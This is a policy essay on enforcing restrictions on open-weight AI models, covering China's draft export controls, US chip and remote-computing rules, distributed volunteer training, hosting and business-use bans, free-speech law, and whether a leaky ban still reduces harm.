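Some companies have already become more selective about which models they open. Much early work on open models was based on Meta's Llama models, but Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026. It later published the weights of a different model. On 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a flagship with 2.4 trillion parameters, without publishing its weights. Smaller Qwen4 models will be open, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*.

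Alibaba kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, so it may have returned to an old commercial practice when it released Qwen4-Max without open weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, instead presents the decision as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Selling access to its best model earns a company money, and giving away smaller ones keeps outside developers interested in those. The launch is weak evidence of government pressure, but it shows that the most popular publisher of open models feels no obligation to publish all its models.

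Chinese developers have also made their new models worse at hacking. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba filtered material on cyberattacks out of Qwen4-Max's training data but tried to keep the model's defensive skills. A month earlier, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

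Filtering the training data is harder for volunteers to undo than trained refusals, because restoring the missing knowledge requires finding suitable material and training the model on it. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this in 2025 by filtering text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, but could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. Filtering may work less well for hacking, because finding and fixing security flaws requires much of the knowledge an attacker needs. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that no current method could eliminate the risk.

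If developers keep using this filtering, new open models could keep improving at most tasks while becoming less useful to attackers. Older models without the filtering would still be available, and attackers might keep using them for years.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government had begun considering limits on open models by the end of summer 2026. CNAS (2026), a Washington research centre, cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release.

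On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six that companies could not export at all and 17 that would need a licence. The licence requirement covers the weights, source code and architecture of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

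- the developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures when exported.

The test based on training compute would catch no existing Chinese model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including K3, exceeded the limit on parameters. Models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai were below it, but ChinaTalk expects their next models to exceed it. A developer could avoid this limit by designing a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test is harder to avoid because the draft names no ranking organisation and lists many measures, from overall performance to how often people use the model.

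Under the draft, the same model would face different rules depending on how it reached a foreign user.

| How the model leaves China | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| A foreigner uses it through an app or programming interface | No control |
| The weights are already public | No control |
| The developer publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Licence, which may be automatic |
| The developer runs a restricted model on its own servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
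| A foreign company gets a private copy of a restricted model's weights | Licence |
| The technology is on the prohibited list | No export |

ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public weights gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The ministry has also promised that automatic licences will be easy to get. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, describes the result as "immediate approval upon filing".

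Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the stricter prohibited list includes AI technology that generates malicious code, disguises it from detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies. The ban is not yet law, but if it took effect and the authorities decided that a general-purpose model met this description, its developer could not legally publish it. This possibility already gives companies a strong reason to remove hacking skills from their models before release.

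One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect at once. Since 16 October, exporters of any listed technology have had to register each export beforehand, including when they license weights to a foreign company. It is less clear whether posting weights on a public website counts as an export. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

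The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue changes as proposed. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on the promised exemptions until the final rules appear.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a sign that Beijing might move away from its long support for open models. Several other readers of the draft think Beijing is only showing that it can cut off the supply. Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* argues that China is not doing so now. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* explains that the government would learn which companies are sending what abroad and gain a veto that it promises not to use, though it could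 later withdraw that promise. Foreigners may keep using Chinese models through an app or programming interface, which leaves them dependent on the provider.

The draft supports this second reading because it offers automatic licences for open releases, which a government that wanted to end them would be unlikely to do. But companies are already changing what they release, and they may become more cautious even if officials never formally refuse a release. Before spending a large sum on training, a developer must consider whether officials will still approve publication when the training is finished.

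Fear of attacks seems a more likely reason to use the switch than fear of political opposition. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that officials are confident in their control of the Chinese internet, where people must pass several identity checks to reach a large audience. Some political restrictions are also trained into the models' weights.

The draft matters to the futility claim even if Beijing never refuses a licence. China could reduce the supply of new open models by refusing a few large companies, without having to find private copies. The US government has no such power over Chinese developers and can only put pressure on them from abroad. If both governments decided that open releases were too dangerous, together they could stop most of the companies that publish leading models.

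### Could volunteers train their own?

If companies stopped publishing, volunteers might pool their computers and train new models from scratch. The main obstacle used to be communication. Chips in a data centre exchange results after every step of training, over connections far faster than the internet. In 2023, Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that needs much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for many steps, then sends the others the net change in its weights. The sites average these changes and continue training from the result.

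Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, across three continents. The sites exchanged results only once every 100 training steps and compressed them, which cut the traffic about 400-fold. In March 2026, a project called Templar finished Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers called the training run the largest of its kind. It had more than 20 participants, who earned cryptocurrency for their work.

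A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Covenant-72B, that gives

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³.

The table compares this with other runs. The figures for the last two rows are Epoch's estimates.

| Model | Who trained it | Calculations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect and partners, over the internet | 6 × 10²² | About 1/8,000 |
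| Covenant-72B (2026) | Templar's participants, over the internet | 5 × 10²³ | About 1/1,000 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss public institutions, on a supercomputer | 6 × 10²⁴ | About 1/80 |
| Largest Chinese models, to October 2026 | Chinese companies | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1/25 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

Covenant-72B performed roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released in July 2023, so it was nearly three years behind even the open models of its day. In May 2025, Nous Research announced a larger run, which would train a 40-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. That run would use about ten times as much computation as Covenant-72B, but still only a quarter as much as the largest Chinese runs.

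Training also needs a lot of memory, usually about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer must store the weights, the planned changes to them and a record of earlier changes. A full copy of Covenant-72B took about 1.2 terabytes. Each participant ran eight data-centre chips to hold it, so someone with a gaming card could not have joined. A model the size of K3 would need about 45 terabytes at every site, or roughly 30 groups of eight chips. Researchers are working on ways to split one copy between many home computers, but this requires the computers to communicate much more often.

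Around the end of 2025, Epoch found that the largest training runs over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs, but were about 1,000 times smaller. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years. But growing 20-fold is much easier from a handful of machines than from thousands. A project on the scale of Grok 4 would need as much hardware as a very large data centre, and the hardware's owners would have to forgo whatever else they could earn with it.

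Volunteers could still create a danger without catching up to the frontier, because they only need a model capable enough to help someone do serious harm. That threshold stays fixed while training becomes more efficient. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. If that continued and training runs over the internet grew only fivefold a year, volunteers could match Grok 4 in roughly two and a half years. That projection is optimistic because many of the efficiency gains come from companies, as DiLoCo did, and companies may stop publishing their methods.

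Governments could pay for new models more easily than volunteers could. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus published its training data and code as well as its weights, and trained it with about 13 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of national AI projects outside the United States and China, reports that 40 government-backed model projects disclose how they build their models. Seventeen start from scratch, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and four do both. So 23 of the 40 rely at least partly on weights that someone else published, and most of the others are far too small to replace Alibaba or DeepSeek.

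## Where can a restriction on open models be enforced?

A government can ban training, release, hosting, use or possession, and each of these five bans has a point of control where it can be enforced. Across this list, the number of parties that must comply grows from a few dozen to almost everyone, as the rough counts in the table show.

| Point of control | Who must comply | How a breach comes to light | Main gap |
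|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A few chip suppliers, the owners of large data centres and some dozens of developers | Chip sales, customer records, electricity use | Chips and data centres beyond the government's reach |
| Release | About a dozen companies that publish leading models | The weights appear online | Foreign developers and leaks |
| Hosting | A few model websites and some dozens of cloud companies | Anyone can search the website | Foreign hosts and peer-to-peer networks |
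| Business use | Millions of firms | Audits, contracts, informers | Copies on a firm's own servers, renamed models |
| Private possession | Everyone with a computer | Police search a device | Police search very few devices |

### Training

Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, so a government can restrict training by controlling who gets the chips. US rules stop companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced ones, but until late 2026 these companies could apparently rent them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips while data centres in the region sold computing time to Chinese customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS),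 the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that renting out computing power was not an export.

BIS changed course with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train models for those companies (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

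An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training typically achieves around 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 750 chips would need about two years for the 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in the largest Chinese training runs:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (750 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.7 × 10⁷ seconds.

A company could try renting 750 chips in each of ten data centres and combining them with a method like DiLoCo. The rule counts data centres that share a workload as one, but each owner sees only its own customer and may not know about the other nine.

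BIS relies on companies to check one another. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

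Chinese developers seem to expect the rule to hurt them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 might then not appear until mid-2027. The estimates are anonymous, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to stress the damage. The rule slows closed Chinese models as much as open ones, so it reduces the supply of open models only because Chinese companies publish so many of them.

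The rule has several weaknesses. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for everything in it, because BIS had supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, and Congress has not passed that bill. Smugglers can also move chips that a supplier sold lawfully. In November the Commerce Department put the Nvidia customer Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on suspicion of diverting chips to China. Former export-control official Chris McGuire said the listing would have almost no effect because it lacked a designation that covers chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says, however, that a separate rule already covers the advanced ones.

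Chinese chips could eventually fill the gap. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Z.ai and DeepSeek were working with Huawei on systems built from its processors. China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training, and Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Developers can also get by with less computing power. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that it matched models three or four times as large.

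Closed developers can also restrict access to the outputs that rivals use for distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company has since stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such defences would affect Chinese companies sooner than the computing rule, because distillation helps them refine existing models. The computing rule affects pre-training, which they need for new flagship models. But distillers can hide behind false accounts and proxy networks, so closed developers have to detect them by patterns in their requests.

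In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed a much broader limit. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Countries would also have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to registered sites that inspectors could monitor. At the same 40 per cent efficiency, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

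The treaty would therefore have forbidden the Swiss model Apertus and every leading Chinese model. Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet, used about half the permitted maximum, and its participants had only eight chips each, so inspectors looking for larger groups might not have noticed them. Efficiency gains could also undermine the limit. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a run of 10²⁴ calculations in four years would achieve what takes 64 times as many now. MIRI's researchers would also restrict research into better training methods, but that is harder to monitor than chips. Their plan also depends on an agreement between two governments that were tightening controls against each other in late 2026.

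### Release by the developer

Few companies publish leading models, and everyone can see when they do. But by then anyone can download the weights, so a rule on releases has to deter developers beforehand or require them to get permission.

The Biden administration's last major AI rule, published in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, it also covered weights that a company produced abroad, if the company used advanced chips made with American technology. But the rule exempted any model whose weights the developer had published, so a company that would have needed a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer could have posted them online without one. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that provisions like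 this made the control largely symbolic.

The exemption made more sense in January 2025 than it seems to now. The threshold was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, and open models were further behind, so officials could reasonably worry more about a rival obtaining the best closed models. But the exemption had no upper limit, so it would still have applied if an open model had later reached the frontier.

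The rule was never tested in practice. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in the same document that restricted remote computing.

Members of Congress from both parties had tried to go further in May 2024 with the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the Commerce Department clearer authority to require licences for exporting AI systems, including open ones. A House committee approved it by a large majority, but it did not become law. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* objected that such controls would be "porous and ineffective" and could disrupt innovation. They would also miss most leading open models, which Chinese companies publish without needing an American licence. China's draft export controls would apply to those companies directly.

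Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

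The largest Chinese training runs used about twice the 10²⁵ calculations at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. A developer that puts such a model on the European market must therefore meet all the Act's duties for systemic-risk models unless it can rebut the presumption. The European Commission can fairly easily fine a company with customers in Europe, but it has much less power over one that earns nothing there and only posts files on a website. The Commission could order the recall of an open model, but this would mainly affect hosts and businesses.

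Model weights can leak, as happened with LLaMA and "miqu", so any law that forbids publishing them also has to require companies to guard them.

### Hosting

Breaches are easiest to spot where models are hosted, because a website that offers a model to the public has to let the public find it. The American law on TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, shows how a ban on hosting can work. In 2024 Congress forbade app stores and hosting companies to support the app unless its owner sold it. The companies faced penalties of up to $5,000 for each user, while users faced none. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and Apple and Google promptly removed the app from their stores for almost a month. President Trump, however, repeatedly postponed enforcement.

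A similar law for Kimi K3 would quickly remove it from American websites and cloud services, though not from ModelScope or peer-to-peer networks. The law would also have to define hosting. A cloud company that runs K3 for its customers knows which model it is running, but one that only rents out servers may not, since a customer can bring a copy and run it privately. Legislators could require cloud companies to ask customers which models they run, as BIS requires chip suppliers to ask who a data centre's customers are, but a customer can lie more easily about which model it runs than about its own ownership.

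A hosting ban matters most for very large models, because most people who want to run one have to rent the hardware.

### Business use

Some bans on business and official use already exist. A Department of Homeland Security order keeps DeepSeek's technology out of federal civilian agencies' systems. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that in November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, urged Congress and the administration to extend the ban to other Chinese models, and to forbid them in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. A procurement ban is much easier to enforce than a ban on all firms, because a contractor has to make promises to the government to get paid and risks prosecution for fraud if it lies about its software.

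Nobody knows how many American companies use Chinese models. Open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of American demand on OpenRouter in August, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, probably attracts customers who compare prices. Its figures may therefore overstate open-weight models' share among businesses in general. But they leave out companies that run models on their own servers, so the committees warned in their report that such data could "drastically understate" use.

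Enforcing a ban on Chinese models would raise different problems at each of the three companies that the committees examined. Airbnb says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, so a ban on hosting them would be enough to affect it. DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models and checks their files for tampering, so it has records that an auditor could read. Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The ban's drafters would have to decide whether that model is still Chinese, and how much further training would make it American. If any amount were enough, companies could evade the ban with a little training. But if a model always counted as Chinese regardless of further training, the ban would cover thousands of models whose makers may not know all the earlier models theirs were built from.

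In 2024 the Commerce Department used its powers over foreign technology to stop Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling antivirus software to Americans and then from updating it. Customers who kept using the software faced no penalty, but antivirus software soon becomes unreliable without updates. A downloaded model keeps working without them, so a similar ban on a foreign model would stop new commercial dealings but leave existing copies usable.

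American customers would bear the cost of such a ban. The committees found that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when a company pays for online access. That is the extreme case, and a better model may need fewer tokens or attempts, but the difference gives firms a strong reason to oppose a ban or look for ways around it.

### Private possession

A ban on private possession would cover everyone, but the authorities could rarely detect a breach, because the police would usually find a copy of a model only when they searched a computer for another reason.

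Britain's approach is to forbid a narrow class of tools. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, punishable by up to five years in prison. Police who found such a tool while searching a suspect's computer for these images could also charge him with possessing it, even if they could not prove that he had used it. Almost nobody has a lawful reason to keep one, so the offence threatens few innocent people. It would not cover a general image model merely because someone could misuse it.

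Senator Hawley introduced a far broader bill in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek published R1, to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. The bill did not single out people with private copies, but downloading a Chinese model could count as importing it, and the penalties, taken from export law, run to 20 years in prison. It has not become law. *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, in The National Law Review, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads. That figure includes repeated and automated downloads, so far fewer people hold copies, but there are still too many for prosecutors to pursue more than a few.

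### Why Kimi K3 did not lead to a ban

In the summer of 2026, the US government came close enough to acting against Chinese open models that the companies involved responded publicly. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. According to Uren, the model ranked third on one independent index, second on another and first in a comparison of website programming. Moonshot said K3 trailed the most powerful closed models.

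By 24 July, senior officials had accused Moonshot of copying. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the company had built a "sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation of American models. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Moonshot attributed K3's improvement to architectural changes.

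Distillation may have contributed to K3's performance without explaining most of it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think it could account for the result, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thought its effect was overstated. Ball's view is somewhat more credible because OpenAI was among the companies complaining about distillation. One of The Business Times' sources blamed part of the later delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 on better defences against distillation, which suggests that it matters to at least some Chinese developers.

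Neither of Bessent's threats would have banned the model. An Entity List designation restricts exports to a company, so it would have made it harder for Moonshot to obtain American technology but would not have forbidden Americans to download K3. Treasury sanctions would have stopped Americans from paying Moonshot for its service. It is less clear whether they would also have covered free weights on another company's website, since the court in the Tornado Cash case limited sanctions to things that somebody can own and control.

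A group of companies published an open letter on open-weight models on 24 July. By 28 July, Anthropic and Nvidia had come out against blanket bans (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). Nvidia had an obvious interest, since it sells the chips that run open models. Self-interest explains Anthropic's position less easily, because a ban would have removed cheaper competitors, though the mandatory tests and chip controls it still wanted would burden them.

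Moonshot published the weights on schedule. The White House's voluntary testing framework then excluded open-weight models. *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), in the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch, called this distinction strange. The government could still test a Chinese model after its release, because officials can download the weights like anyone else. Its evaluators had already judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier and GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. But the framework did not provide for checking open-weight models before publication, when a bad result could still have changed the developer's decision.

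The threatened punishments did not follow. Zhou found no Entity List designation over distillation by mid-October. Later in the autumn, officials considered making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, the aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that "could anger industry or Beijing". It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

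Enforceability explains only part of this outcome. No American law could have stopped a Chinese company from publishing K3, and after 27 July nobody could recall the weights. But a ban on hosting or business use was still possible, and cost and politics seem to have mattered more there. Reuters' sources mentioned industry and Beijing, not the difficulty of catching offenders. The disclosure plan also suggests this. Like a ban on business use, it would require the government to know which companies use Chinese models, so officials who thought such use impossible to detect would have had little reason to consider the plan.

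The administration was willing to upset industry and Beijing when it restricted rented computing in November, but the direct costs fell on chip suppliers, foreign data centres and Chinese developers. A ban on using the models would have raised costs for American companies that had already built products on them. The November rule was still contentious. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

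### What can domestic law and export controls each reach?

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, argues that a state can end business use and hosting of open models without stopping downloads. Past software bans support his argument, since commercial intermediaries mostly complied while determined people kept their copies.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Judging by the American rules, such controls have the best chance with chips, because few companies make the advanced ones, and with closed weights, because a developer has to hand them over before anyone else can run them. Since November, American export law has also covered large amounts of rented computing. Published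 weights are a poor target, and the 2025 rule exempted them.

The two arguments concern different kinds of law. Mollick's argument relies on a government's power over companies in its own country, which covers their use of Chinese models as well as American ones. Export controls govern what leaves the United States, but K3 was coming in, so they could affect it only through the American chips that Moonshot used to train it. A government would therefore need a domestic rule to stop American businesses from using K3 in 2026, but chip controls would be a better way to delay Kimi K4.

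Even the reach of export law over closed models is uncertain. The June 2026 order to Anthropic treated access by foreigners as requiring an export licence, but according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. If courts decided that it does not, the government could still control the transfer of the weights, but it would need another legal basis for restricting who may use a closed model.

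### Are weights speech?

Any American restriction on publishing weights may face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) observes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech. *Bernstein* protected source code because programmers read it to exchange ideas, but nobody can learn an author's ideas by reading 2.8 trillion numbers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, so a law can regulate them for what they do. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions based on function even for source code, which is far more expressive.

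There are also reasons to treat a ban on open models as a restriction on speech. Developers choose the training data and decide how a model should answer, so the weights reflect their judgement even if an algorithm set the numbers. People also use models to write and to find information. A ban on printing presses would restrict speech even though a press itself expresses nothing. According to another essay in Lawfare, American rules on AI could fail in court unless legislators pay close attention to exactly what they are regulating.

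The reason for a restriction may matter as much as whether weights count as speech. If weights are not speech and the rule doesn't burden anyone's speech, the government needs only an ordinary justification. If weights are speech but the rule concerns what a model can do, such as help someone make a pathogen, courts would probably apply the test that the ban on DeCSS passed in *Corley*. A ban imposed because models repeat Beijing's opinions would face a far stricter test, under which the government needs a compelling reason and must use the least restrictive means.

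Moonshot, as a foreign company acting abroad, has no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want its model may have a right to receive it. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it. A ban on a Chinese product can still survive, as the TikTok ruling of 2025 shows, but the justices in that case relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data. That reason applies to a Chinese chatbot but not to weights on a private server, which need not send data to anyone. To ban the weights, the government would need another reason, such as hidden flaws in the model or its usefulness to attackers.

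Licensing is legally riskier than punishing a harmful release afterwards, because courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission to speak. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights, whether or not they turn out to be speech. The model is a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. For weights, a scheme along those lines would need:

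- clear standards for approving or refusing a release;
- a short deadline for the decision;
- prompt review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

A regulator that sent developers unpublished letters without explaining the danger, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic, would fail most of these requirements. The proposed MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would need to include them in its text or its regulations.

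A quick decision is especially important for model weights. Open models trail closed ones by an average of four months, so a developer who won after a year in court would be publishing an outdated model. A judge could not let the developer publish in the meantime, because the weights could not be recalled if the government later won. The deadline therefore has to allow time for serious tests without delaying the release so long that the model is outdated.

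Restrictions on research are harder to defend, because scientific papers are clearly speech. Under MIRI's proposal to limit work on training methods, the government might have to block publications, and it would probably have to show that each one posed an imminent threat to national security. In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

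## Is a ban that leaks still worth having?

Every ban on open models would leak. Private copies of Kimi K3 would survive an American ban on hosting it, and a Chinese developer could ignore an American ban on publishing. But people also evade taxes and drive too fast, and hardly anyone thinks governments should abolish taxes or speed limits as a result. A leaky ban is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. Whether it does depends mostly on the kind of harm the model could do.

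The Soviet Union violated the treaty against biological weapons on a large scale, but *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that such agreements still matter. Only one state, Syria, has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists cannot admit to working on them, so the weapons probably affect world affairs much less than they otherwise would. A ban on publishing dangerous models could have a similar effect, since a developer that has to hide its model cannot easily advertise it or build a community of users. The comparison works less well for people who already have a copy, because a small model can run on one computer, while a secret weapons programme needs laboratories and staff.

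### How much harm would it prevent?

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse an open model and a ban stops 900 of them. This is generous, since few of the earlier software bans did as well. If the model produces fake nude images or fraudulent emails, the harm grows roughly in line with the number of people misusing it, so the ban prevents about 90 per cent of it. The harm the other 100 still do is not a reason to drop the ban.

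A ban can do even better than that if the authorities are overstretched. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse may overwhelm the police. If officers can investigate 200 cases a month, a ban that cuts the monthly number from 2,000 to 200 lets them investigate every case instead of one in ten.

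For other harms, one success is enough to do most of the damage. A pathogen that spreads around the world could kill millions of people, and a second release might add little to the toll. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The numbers in the table are invented.

| People with access | Chance that each succeeds | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one |
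|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |

The ban cuts the average number of successes by 90 per cent in both cases. If each attack does separate damage, the harm also falls by 90 per cent. But if the first success does nearly all the damage, the last column is the relevant measure. It shows that the ban helps a great deal when each person is unlikely to succeed, and much less when the model makes success fairly easy.

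The example also assumes that the people who evade the ban are no more dangerous than those who give up, but they may be the most determined. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 are casual, with a 0.05 per cent chance of success each, and 100 are determined, with a 0.55 per cent chance each. The average is still 0.1 per cent, and the chance of at least one success without a ban is still 63 per cent. If the ban stops only the casual people, that chance falls to 42 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent.

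Supporters of a ban can accept all this and still have a strong case. If the attack would kill a million people, lowering its probability from 63 to 42 per cent would save more than 200,000 lives on average, and lowering it to 9.5 per cent would save more than 500,000. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, expect that restricting access to some capabilities will become increasingly necessary as AI systems improve.

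In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a less encouraging estimate. He considered technologies so destructive and easy to use that a few people who want mass destruction could devastate civilisation. He thought halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether it would take one of them, hundreds, or many more. He treated each factor of ten in the number needed as roughly equally likely. Halving is about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so his figures fit an uncertainty of three to six factors of ten. On the same reasoning, a 90 per cent cut, which is one factor of ten, would reduce the risk by 17 to 33 per cent. Bostrom was discussing changes in people's motives, but the arithmetic also applies to a ban that keeps the technology from some of the people who want mass destruction.

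The ban's protection also weakens over time. If the 100 people who evade it each make one attempt a year, with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success over ten years is 63 per cent, the same as in a single year without the ban. Against this kind of harm, a leaky ban mostly delays it, and the ban's value depends on what people do with the extra time.

### What does one more release add?

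All these figures assume that the banned model is what makes the harm possible. If an attacker could do the same with a search engine or an older model, a ban on the new one prevents very little. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the marginal risk of open models in six steps:

- identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
- describe the risk that exists without open models;
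- describe the existing defences;
- look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
- judge how easily people could defend themselves against the addition;
- state the assumptions and uncertainties.

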